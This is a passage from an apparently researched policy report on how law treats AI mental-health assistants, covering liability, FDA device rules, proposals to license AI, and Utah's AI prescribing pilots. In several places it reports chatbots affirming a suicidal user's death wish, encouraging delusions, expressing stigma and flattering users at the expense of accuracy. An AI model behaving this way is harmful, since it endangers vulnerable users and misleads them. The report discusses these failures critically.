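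More generally, a missing licence does not show that the treatment was bad. New York's highest court reasoned this way in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a patient sued an unlicensed chiropractor after she became paralysed. The state legislature later changed the rule, so that unlicensed medical practice that causes an injury now counts as initial evidence of negligence. Where the newer rule does not apply, a company could defend itself with evidence that its model's advice was as good as a doctor's. The claim in *Garcia* that survived under this doctrine concerned a law on sexual conduct towards minors, not a licensing law.

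The argument is weaker still for Maya, because Illinois treats the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, not conclusive proof, and her assistant has probably not breached the state's therapy act.

### Terms of use and Section 230

A company can use its terms to tell users not to rely on its assistant for medical advice and to limit what it will pay if something goes wrong. Courts often enforce such limits when users lose money or data, but they are more reluctant when someone has died, and many refuse if the company was grossly negligent. Adam Raine was also a minor, and minors can usually cancel their contracts. A state that sues for civil penalties never agreed to the terms.

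The defence of misuse has a similar weakness. A maker is not normally liable for a use it could not foresee, but according to the Lines complaint, Altman has acknowledged that many people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". A company that expects people to discuss their troubles with its assistant will struggle to persuade a jury that Maya misused it by doing so.

Section 230 covers only what other people post, and an assistant's reply to Maya is new text from the company's own model. The company could argue that the reply only reworks her prompts and other people's writing, but this would require a very broad reading of the statute. The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on the First Amendment. The Innovation Attorney, in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, treated whether Section 230 covers AI output as undecided in mid-2026 and thought that Florida's criminal investigation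 of OpenAI might produce the first answer. Until an appeals court rules, the defence is probably weak but could still end a case early.

### Maya's second week under each standard

Suppose Maya tells an AI assistant that she has thought of suicide, and later injures herself. The table compares four replies the assistant might have given. It assumes that the assistant's maker owed her a duty of care and that the reply contributed to her injury, although both would be disputed.

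| The assistant's reply | Reasonable company | Reasonable professional | Safe product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a crisis-line number, then returns to the exercise | Arguable: depends on what the company's tests had shown | Probably a breach: nobody asked how serious the danger was | Probably not defective |
| Asks about a plan, urges her to call someone tonight and keeps talking | Probably adequate | Better, but incomplete without follow-up | Probably not defective |
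| Ends the conversation | Arguable | Probably a breach, as abandonment | Arguable: some claimants want this feature |
| Agrees that she would be better off dead | Breach if reasonable testing would have caught it | Breach | Probably defective |

The last reply would probably fail all three standards. The standards differ most on the first reply, which is also the most ordinary. A counsellor who read out a telephone number and went back to the worksheet would find that hard to justify. But an ordinary consumer might expect no more of a general assistant, and the company could say it had followed usual industry practice.

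The standards also concern different moments. A court would judge a counsellor on what she did with Maya that evening. Nobody at the company knew about Maya, so in a negligence claim the court would examine decisions the company made months earlier: how it tested the model on suicidal messages, which faults it found, and whether it released the model anyway. Under the product standard, the court would consider only the assistant as it was when Maya used it, so she would not have to reconstruct those decisions.

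Lines asks the court to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when a user discusses methods of suicide. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, a young man who died in 2025, similarly complain that it was designed to act as an "unlicensed confidant/therapist" and to stay engaged with suicidal users. Ending the conversation could save the life of a user whom the model is encouraging towards suicide. But it might also remove the only support Maya has when she is alone at two in the morning. A counsellor who walked out when a client mentioned suicide would probably lose her licence. If courts judge assistants only as products, they may push companies towards a response that the therapist's own standard forbids.

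### Who pays

When a counsellor's carelessness injures a client, her malpractice insurer usually pays the damages and her legal fees. A typical American policy covers up to $1 million for one claim and $3 million in a year. If she works for a clinic, the clinic is also liable for what she does in the course of her job, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Her insurer will ask about past complaints and can raise her premium or refuse to renew the policy, which gives her another reason to be careful.

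A model has no assets to pay damages with, and it is not an employee whose carelessness the company must answer for. A California law, quoted in the Lines complaint, addresses part of this problem by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The company cannot blame its model, just as a clinic cannot escape liability by blaming its counsellor. But the clinic is liable once the client proves that the counsellor was careless, whereas Maya would still have to prove that the company was careless or that its product was defective.

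The maker of a general assistant pays claims from its own funds or whatever business insurance it has bought. Insurers can cover thousands of counsellors because few of them will make a serious mistake in the same year. A fault in one model could lead to thousands of claims at once, which is much harder to insure. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, unofficially counted about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI in October 2026 and suggested that they could push the company towards bankruptcy. That is speculation, but Character Technologies is already bankrupt. Anyone with an unpaid claim against it must now compete with its other creditors for the proceeds of the platform's sale.

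## Medical-device rules and the test of intended use

Device law can make a company show that its product works before selling it, whereas a negligence claim usually follows an injury. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies device law to software as well as to pacemakers, but only when the maker intends a medical use. For chatbots, most of the argument is about how the FDA determines that intent.

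### From the definition to the market

Federal law defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Treating depression is plainly a medical use, but cheering someone up after a bad week probably isn't.

Under the regulation in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the FDA looks for the maker's "objective intent", not its private thoughts. The agency can infer this intent from labels, advertising, spoken or written statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. The law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) lists other evidence the agency may weigh, including internal company documents, consumers' own intent and claims never made public.

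In 2016 Congress removed some software functions from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Another covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide on care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for this second exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's history or published guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional. She must be able to check the reasons for them, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

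Software for patients cannot meet the third condition. If a psychologist asks an AI system which therapies suit a client with depression and insomnia, and the system gives reasons she can check, that function may fall outside device law. This exclusion would not apply if the system gave the same answer directly to the client.

The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions in January 2026 without seeking public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote innovation in AI, although neither guidance document mentions AI. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency relaxed its approach to some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, and to wellness products that measure things like blood pressure. These changes have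 little relevance to AI conversations about depression.

A product that remains a device falls into one of three classes. Most class I devices carry little risk and need no review before sale. The maker of a class II device usually seeks clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. If a low- or moderate-risk product has no such predecessor, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a new category and sets conditions for it, called special controls. Makers of later products can then seek clearance by showing substantial equivalence to the first. Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, generally need full approval, which has the most demanding evidence requirements.

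A manufacturer still has duties after it sells a device. It normally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must run a quality system, and it needs a new clearance for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To avoid a new review for each change, it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how it will test them. The maker of a language model may update it many times a year, so how often it needed a new clearance would depend largely on how much the FDA allowed in such a plan.

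### Three products on the same path

In 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app from Otsuka and Click Therapeutics, for adults aged 22 and over who take antidepressants for major depression. Over six weeks, users practise remembering the emotions shown on a series of faces and complete short lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy. People wrote all of the content in advance, and the app uses no generative AI.

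Rejoyn's main trial randomly assigned 386 adults already taking antidepressants to use either Rejoyn or a sham app. After six weeks, scores on a 60-point depression scale had fallen by about nine points with Rejoyn and about seven with the sham. The difference was statistically significant in some analyses but not others, depending on which participants were counted. A two-point difference is small, but investigators attributed no side effects to the app, and patients used it alongside their usual treatment. In clearing the app, the FDA accepted this balance of benefit and risk, which is a much weaker endorsement than saying the app can replace a therapist.

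Slingshot AI presents its product Ash as falling outside medical-device rules. At an FDA meeting in 2025, Thomas Hull, a psychologist speaking for the company, described Ash as a low-risk wellness product that helps people with stress and relationships. He said users repeatedly see notices that it cannot diagnose them and that they must combine it with professional care.

To use this exit under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product must be intended by its maker only for general wellness and must present a low risk. A company may claim that its product helps people relax, manage stress or gain self-esteem. It may not claim to help treat an anxiety disorder, though it may say that tracking sleep and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". A company can easily keep its marketing within these limits, but keeping a chatbot within them is much harder because the model writes new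 sentences for each user. News coverage of the Illinois ban described Ash as an AI therapy product. If a company used that phrase in its own advertising, the FDA could cite it as evidence of a medical purpose.

A chatbot is less certain to meet the second condition, low risk. The FDA's examples of products that are too risky include sunlamps, lasers and implants, which can all injure the body. But the agency also advises makers to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate therapy software such as Rejoyn. A chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy could therefore fail this condition even if its advertising makes only modest claims. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, told the FDA that the two categories overlap because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

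If a product meets both conditions, the FDA does not intend to check whether it is a device, or to enforce the rules on review and injury reports. The agency adds that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

One passage in the guidance could discourage good advice. It says that a product loses its wellness status if its interface or functions refer to specific diseases, or if its prompts recommend specific clinical action. The passage probably does not apply to conversation, because it follows a discussion of sensors and the guidance elsewhere allows wellness software to mention anxiety. If it did apply, a company that let its chatbot tell Maya she might have depression and should see a psychiatrist would risk having the chatbot classed as a medical device.

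A general assistant falls outside the device rules at the first step, the test of intended use, because its maker says it never intended a medical use and cites its terms of service. The maker doesn't usually need the exclusion for wellness products, and might struggle to qualify for it, since people use the assistant for far more than wellness.

### Disclaimers and what the assistants do

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid people to use its services for tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some news outlets reported that ChatGPT would stop giving medical advice. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. Google tells users in its terms not to rely on its generative AI services for medical or mental-health advice. Anthropic's policy classes therapy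 and mental-health guidance as high-risk. Businesses that offer either to consumers through Claude must have a qualified professional review the output.

These policies mostly restrict customers. They don't stop a model from answering Maya, and the study of ChatGPT histories suggests that it would answer her supportively. If her request counted as seeking licensed advice, she would be the one breaking the terms, even though the company's product gave the advice.

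But the gap is smaller than it looks, because reassurance and self-help exercises do not generally require a licence, so her first week may not breach OpenAI's policy. A dosing schedule for her antidepressant would be a clearer breach. In January 2026, OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect medical records and wellness apps to the assistant, and said that it was not for diagnosis or treatment. A regulator could reasonably question whether a person with depression would use it for anything else.

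### Whether known use can become intended use

The intended-use regulation allows the FDA to consider whether a company knows that people use its product for a purpose for which it is "neither labeled nor advertised". That description fits general assistants fairly well. OpenAI has its own figures on suicidal users, and its chief executive has reportedly spoken about people using ChatGPT as a therapist.

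Drug and device companies objected to this part of the regulation for years. RAPS's *FDA finalizes long-awaited intended use rule* reports that they wanted the FDA to delete the clauses on knowledge, which the agency had rarely enforced. The FDA (2021) kept the principle but specified that a firm does not intend a new use solely because it knows that health care providers are using its product that way. The Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022) notes that the agency may still consider such knowledge together with other evidence.

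That limit does not directly help the maker of a general assistant. It applies when health care providers find a new use for a device that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification. An assistant has no such status, and Maya is not a health care provider. So on the wording alone, a disclaimer does not override evidence that the maker knows how the assistant is being used.

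Case law is more favorable to the companies. In 1980 a federal appeals court upheld the FDA's refusal to regulate cigarettes as drugs, even though smokers wanted the effects of nicotine. The court reasoned that consumers' use alone could prove the seller's intent only if they used the product almost exclusively for the relevant purpose. The FDA reversed its position in 1996, relying partly on what manufacturers knew. The Supreme Court rejected the FDA's rules in 2000 on other grounds, so the question of intent remained open.

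General assistants are far from being used almost exclusively for emotional support, which makes up only a small share of conversations in Anthropic's data. A regulator could argue that Congress wrote its exclusions for software functions and that the FDA can assess each function of a product separately. Under that approach, if a company added a "therapist mode", the mode's share of total use would hardly matter, but an ordinary chat window is much harder to divide into functions.

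OpenAI's work with clinicians is weak evidence of medical intent, for the same reasons as under Nevada's law. If the FDA relied on what companies know about their users, the companies would also have a reason to stop publishing figures on suicidal users.

A company's knowledge of how people use its product can therefore support a finding of intended use, but it would probably not be enough by itself. It would matter far more alongside a claim by the company, such as an advertisement in which a user says the assistant cured her depression. The FDA has not pursued this theory. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots did not fall under the agency's purview.

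### The advisory committee's meeting in November 2025

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health. General assistants were largely off the agenda. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would concern medical devices, not broadly available AI tools.

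The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical product that the agency presented to its advisers. A language model would provide therapy to adults with diagnosed major depression who were not seeing a therapist. A doctor would prescribe it to a patient who had refused therapy with a person, and the patient would use it alone at home. The FDA asked about benefits, risks, evidence, monitoring and labeling, and then what would change if the maker removed the doctor's role or offered the product to younger people.

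Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth presented the most favourable evidence. His team trained a chatbot called Therabot on conversations written by experts, after earlier versions trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective replies. In a randomised trial, Therabot users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved substantially. But people in the comparison group were on a waiting list and knew they were getting no treatment. Staff also read every message and intervened when necessary. The trial is good evidence for a closely supervised chatbot, but weaker evidence for one that works alone.

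Brooke Trainum of the APA told the committee that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. Her claim gives too little weight to a randomised trial, though it is fair if she meant unsupervised treatment. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, who study AI and psychology, presented evidence that general models could reinforce delusions and respond unsafely to suicidal prompts. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, identified two underlying weaknesses. Models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and they often fail to detect gaps in their knowledge.

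The committee became more cautious with each step away from a clinician.

| Proposed use | Committee's view | What it wanted to see |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access, with substantial risks | Better comparisons than a waiting list; effects on daily life; counts of missed danger signs |
| Sale without prescription to people already diagnosed | Conceivable only for mild depression | Results as good as under supervision; checks on the diagnosis; long-term safety data |
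| Diagnosis and treatment of depression without a clinician | Beyond what current systems can do reliably | Close agreement with clinicians; extensive randomised trials; a way to stop or get help |
| The same for several conditions | Highest risk | Long research and a very high standard of evidence |
| Prescription for people aged 21 or under | Riskier than for adults | Large trials in young people; continuous clinical oversight; limits on use |

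Members also wanted a doctor to examine the patient first, since drug use or a metabolic illness can look like depression. The doctor would also agree on a plan in case symptoms worsened. Members suggested a one-tap button to connect users to more help. They also wanted labels to make clear that the product is not a human therapist, but one member, Tom Maddox, doubted that reminders could stop people from trusting a machine too much. He thought regulators might have to limit what the product could do.

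Some of this advice could apply to Maya's assistant, which works without a clinician and does not check what else might explain her low mood. But the committee was advising on a product whose maker openly offers it as treatment, and a company that offers the same conversation without that claim can avoid everything in the table.

### No generative therapy product authorised

By late September 2026, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 authorisations, and none was for a generative product for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026). MedTech Dive reported that month that the agency had not yet authorised a generative AI device of any kind. In July the FDA had cleared Motivista, an app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, but the app is not conversational AI.

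Some companies can offer devices to patients before the devices are authorised. The FDA (2025) set up a pilot called TEMPO that lets makers of certain digital devices ask the agency not to enforce some requirements while they collect data. JD Supra's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins* explains that the pilot covers behavioural health and is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare programme for technology-supported care. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the telephone through an AI voice agent. Devices in the pilot must accompany outpatient care that a clinician supervises, so taking part does not permit Limbic to sell an independent AI therapist.

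On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in it. The FDA considers assessing a model's competence somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with tests before sale and supervision afterwards, because a generative system has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. It also considers accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring later. That could help patients get useful products sooner, but Zuckerman had already asked the committee how an understaffed agency would do the monitoring.

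A therapy company often builds on another firm's model and may know little about it. The FDA therefore suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information for reviewers to consult. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the therapy company would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. OpenAI, for example, could file details about a model without making ChatGPT a medical device.

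The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The comment period closed on 19 October. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, but wants the framework to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. By November the FDA had received hundreds of comments but had not yet developed its policy, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Separate guidance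 on clinical evidence for digital mental health products was still on the agency's "under construction" list in September.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British and European law also treats a product as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose, but gives more weight to what the manufacturer says about that purpose. The EU's device regulation defines intended purpose by the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. It has no equivalent of the American clause on known use, so a clear and consistent disclaimer probably protects a general assistant better in the EU than in the United States.

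In February 2025 Britain's regulator, the MHRA, issued guidance on digital mental health products. A product counts as a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does enough with a user's information to go beyond something like a digital leaflet. A chatbot that treats depression would normally qualify, while one for everyday wellbeing might not. Much British medical software is still in the lowest class, in which makers certify their own products. Limbic obtained a higher certification, class IIa, in 2023 for an earlier chatbot that helps refer and assess patients.

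The EU generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which means an independent body must assess it. If such a device uses AI, the EU's AI Act also treats it as high-risk and adds duties on data, human oversight and record-keeping. Those duties were originally due to take effect in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by a year. A general assistant without a medical purpose is not regulated as a medical device, but under the AI Act its maker must still ensure that users know they are dealing with AI.

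### What device law and licensing each provide

Device law regulates the product itself, which suits software that behaves the same way for millions of people. The FDA can require a trial before sale, limit the product to the kinds of patients it worked for in the trial, require the company to report deaths, and control updates. A licensing board does none of this for a counsellor's methods. It checks her training and then usually hears about her work only if somebody complains.

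Authorisation can also affect an injured patient's chances in court. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen warned the advisory committee that companies might use authorisation as a defence against lawsuits. Federal law blocks many state-law claims over class III devices with full approval, but the kind of clearance Rejoyn received gives companies much less protection.

A counsellor's licence covers far more of what a client might raise than a device's clearance does. Rejoyn's clearance covers depression in adults who take antidepressants, but not bereavement or a brother-in-law who beats his son. A counsellor can respond to all three because the state has licensed her to use her judgement. She also owes duties to her client, including confidentiality and referral, whereas a device maker owes most of its regulatory duties to the FDA.

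A patient whose doctor prescribes Rejoyn gets some protection from both the company and the doctor. The company has tested the app and must report serious injuries, and the doctor knows her history and can change the treatment if it fails. Maya's assistant has not been reviewed as a treatment for depression, and she started using it without telling a doctor.

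## Proposals to license the AI system itself

A language model can discuss depression, interpret a blood test and suggest a dose in the same conversation. A professional licence can cover that range more easily than a device clearance can. Since 2025, several doctors, lawyers and legislators have proposed that governments license AI much as they license clinicians. Most of the proposals concern medicine in general, and few deal directly with therapy.

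### What the proposals borrow from a clinician's licence

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI systems prescribe medicines without human approval. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) argued that a licence would suit generative AI better than device review, though they thought independent practice might still go too far. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes their scheme. A model would first take tests of defined skills, much as a doctor takes board examinations. It would then work under supervision in selected health systems, as a new doctor does during a residency. Its licence would list the functions it may perform, the patients it may serve and the supervision each function needs. A hospital could allow fewer functions than the licence does, but not more.

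Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, propose a similar path for systems that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. An AI system there would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. After a supervised period, it might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe alone.

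The most detailed proposal is the *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). ALEC brings together mostly conservative state legislators and businesses to write bills for states to copy. The table compares the three proposals with the higher of Illinois's two counselling licences.

| | Illinois counsellor | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | ALEC draft |
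|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence holder | The counsellor | The AI system | The AI system | The company |
| Entry test | Degree and, usually, two examinations | Tests of defined skills | Medical examinations, at or above the human median | State benchmarks, insurance and a bond |
| Supervised period | 3,360 hours | Pilot in selected health systems | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | Normally two years on a provisional licence |
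| Scope | Set by statute | Listed functions and patients | Defined tasks in a particular setting | Type of service and level of independence |
| Renewal | Periodic, with continuing education | Annual retest and report of clinical results | Every one or two years | Annual performance report |
| Discipline | Fine, suspension or loss of licence | Probation, compulsory patches, suspension or loss of licence | Continuing monitoring | Fine, probation, suspension or loss of licence |
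| Who decides | State department | Ideally a new federal board | New federal office | State licensing division |

The academic proposals favour a federal body because a developer would otherwise have to satisfy 50 states. Bergman would still leave scope of practice and supervision to the states, and Bressman's team would let state medical boards handle discipline. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, were sympathetic but doubted whether boards could acquire the expertise. They also called liability for an AI system's mistakes a "thorny question". Bressman's team would hold the supervising clinician and her institution liable for high-risk work, and make the developer liable as the system acted more independently. Maya's assistant has no supervising clinician or institution, so on that principle its maker would be responsible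 for all of its mistakes.

### The company as licence holder

Under the ALEC draft, a company's licence would have a class for the kind of service and a level, from L0 to L3, for how independently the AI works. Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that do not involve diagnosis. The AI may work from an existing diagnosis, a referral or a "patient-identified condition", so a user who says she is depressed would qualify without seeing a doctor. The FDA's advisers wanted a doctor to examine such patients first.

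The draft also defines when a professional relationship exists, which older practice acts leave open. The relationship exists whenever a licensed company delivers a service to a particular patient who reasonably relies on it for decisions about her health. The company then owes her a professional duty and must meet the standard of care of a reasonable human provider in a similar specialty. A user of a licensed chatbot would therefore have a stronger claim than Megan Garcia had, because the judge in her case found no special relationship between her son and the chatbot company.

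Collecting compensation might be harder. The draft caps damages for pain, distress and other non-economic harm while a company holds a provisional licence and substantially complies with the act, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. It says malpractice insurance should take the number of patients into account, but its example figures, $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, are what a single counsellor typically carries. If one fault injured 3,000 users, that insurance would pay each of them $1,000.

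A company whose AI treats patients must also appoint a doctor as medical director to oversee safety and quality. The appointment alone does not make the director liable for what the AI does. In Illinois, by contrast, a trainee counsellor's supervisor carries full professional responsibility for the trainee's work.

Regulators would have little freedom to tighten the rules. The state could restrict what licensed companies do only if it had substantial evidence of a risk to patients and the approval of two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board. If it did not decide on an application by the deadline, usually 90 days, the company would automatically receive a temporary licence once it swore that it met the minimum requirements. The state could limit a new service to, say, 500 patients, but the company could still treat any consenting patient whom a doctor certified as living in a federally designated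 shortage area. So many Americans live in such areas that this exception could easily undo the limit.

ALEC posts drafts before its members vote on them, and this one was not among the health or technology policies that ALEC adopted at its annual meeting in July 2026. Its supporters have not given up. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a nearly identical text from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, is dated 17 August.

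ALEC did adopt a different model bill on mental health, the *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act*. As drafted, it lets the supplier of a mental-health chatbot register with the state and file a policy on the chatbot's purposes, limits and response to danger. The bill states that registration is not a licence to practise therapy. Yet registration would protect the supplier from almost any claim over the chatbot's design or output, unless the supplier acted with fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A counsellor's licence does not give this protection. The bill covers only products that suppliers clearly and frequently market for therapy or mental health conditions, so it would not apply to Maya's assistant.

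### Whether Maya's assistant would need a licence

The *Clinical AI Services Act* applies more widely, covering any service that people "reasonably" use for clinical functions, such as recommending treatment for a specific patient, even if the company markets it for something else. The maker of a general assistant would cite another clause, which requires no licence for merely developing or privately operating a model, as long as nobody markets or deploys it as a clinical service. It is unclear which clause would prevail for a product that millions of people use for their health but whose maker disclaims that use.

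Even if the act covered it, the assistant would probably not need a licence for Maya's first week. The draft exempts "advisory" AI for preventive, chronic or non-critical conditions, and persistent low mood fits that description. Advisory AI offers options or therapeutic suggestions and leaves the user to decide. But fully autonomous AI, which treats people independently, always needs a licence. This is a difficulty for the company because an assistant that leads Maya through an exercise step by step and adjusts it to her answers comes close to treating her, whereas one that only suggests the exercise is advising her.

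Maya's second week is harder to classify. Advisory AI needs a licence if it deals with a critical or time-sensitive condition and people reasonably rely on it in place of clinical judgement. The draft treats a condition as time-sensitive if delay would probably lead to rapid deterioration, irreversible illness or death. A passing thought of suicide may not meet that test, but a plan to act tonight surely would. The assistant could therefore be exempt when a conversation begins and need a licence twenty minutes later. Its maker could not get a licence mid-conversation, so the company would have to obtain one in advance for an assistant that mostly drafts emails, or have the assistant stop advising Maya and direct her to a person.

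The Cicero Institute argues that people will use AI for their health whatever legislatures do, and that states can only choose whether this happens inside or outside the regulated system. That is a good reason for a licence to cover general assistants, but the institute's own draft would leave most of these assistants' conversations about mental health outside that system.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

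Utah has come closest to letting AI practise, although through temporary agreements rather than licences. The agreements waive particular rules so that a company can test a product under state supervision. In January 2026 the state made one with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that a patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4.

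Supervision of Doctronic loosens in three phases. For each group of medicines, the company's doctors approve the first 250 renewals before they reach a pharmacy, review the next 1,000 soon afterwards, and then check random samples. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must pass complex cases to a doctor, and the state can cancel the pilot at any time if it misses safety benchmarks. These limits amount to a narrow scope of practice, but they come from an agreement between the company and state officials, not from a statute.

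On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. Its members argued that a doctor who renews a prescription also has to look for side effects, reconsider the dose and decide whether the medicine still works. Without that assessment, a patient might stay on a poor treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied that the AI also asks about side effects, interactions and effectiveness, that doctors were still approving every renewal, and that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The immediate danger was probably small as long as doctors approved each renewal. The board's complaint about not being consulted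 is stronger, because its members have experience of judging whether someone is fit to practise, and the state left them out when it first made that judgement about a machine. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

Bressman, who supports licensing, criticised the pilot in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). In his view, Utah was letting a company define its own benchmarks, persuade officials that they were adequate, and study the results later. He compared this to American medicine before 1910, when a report on medical schools exposed huge differences in training and led to common standards. He also thought the software met the FDA's definition of a device, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

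Between January and September, Doctronic received 2,317 renewal requests and its AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. The system may be properly cautious, or it may not yet be able to handle most ordinary renewals. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no harm to patients. News From The States found that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though outside testers had identified potential weaknesses if someone deliberately tried to mislead the system.

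In October Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions for acne. The plan again has three stages (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), which partly answers Bressman's objection.

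*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists two more participants, August AI and Legion. Legion is an online psychiatry company, and its pilot covers renewals of psychiatric medicines, so it is the most relevant to someone like Maya. But a doctor can check the renewal of an antidepressant for a stable patient by comparing the AI's decision with her own and recording whether they agree. Therapy is much harder to check, because two good therapists might say quite different things to Maya on the same evening and both might help her.

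### What an examination could show

An examination score is evidence of how a counsellor will treat clients partly because she will also have treated clients under supervision by the time she practises alone. A model can answer the same questions after being trained on many textbooks, without that experience, so its score is much weaker evidence of how it will treat anyone.

The result also depends on what the examiners mark. Medical Economics describes a study from April 2026 in which researchers gave 21 leading models 29 standard patient cases. The models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, so an examiner who marked only the final answer would have passed most of them. But more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that a doctor should consider before settling on one. For Maya's low mood, that list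 might include bipolar disorder, thyroid disease and heavy drinking.

Supporters of licensing disagree about how much examinations should count. Bergman's team would require high scores on the tests that doctors take. Bressman wrote that passing a board-style examination was "no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can excel at it and still invent facts, flatter users or respond unpredictably to real patients. He wants examiners to measure those faults directly. Bergman's team could fairly reply that its examination is only the first stage, and that clinicians would look for such faults during the supervised period. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further test, based on a shared collection of ethical dilemmas, which national regulators would enforce.

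Two studies from 2025 suggest what examiners might test in AI therapy. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, by Moore, Grabb and colleagues, compared models' behaviour with published guidance for therapists. The models, including newer and larger ones, expressed stigma towards people with some conditions and sometimes encouraged delusions. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, by Iftikhar and colleagues, describes a review by licensed psychologists of conversations in which models were told to use techniques such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The study identified 15 kinds of ethical risk, including replies that imposed a solution on the client or imitated empathy. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are a better guide to what an examination should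 cover than to how often current models fail.

### What trials add

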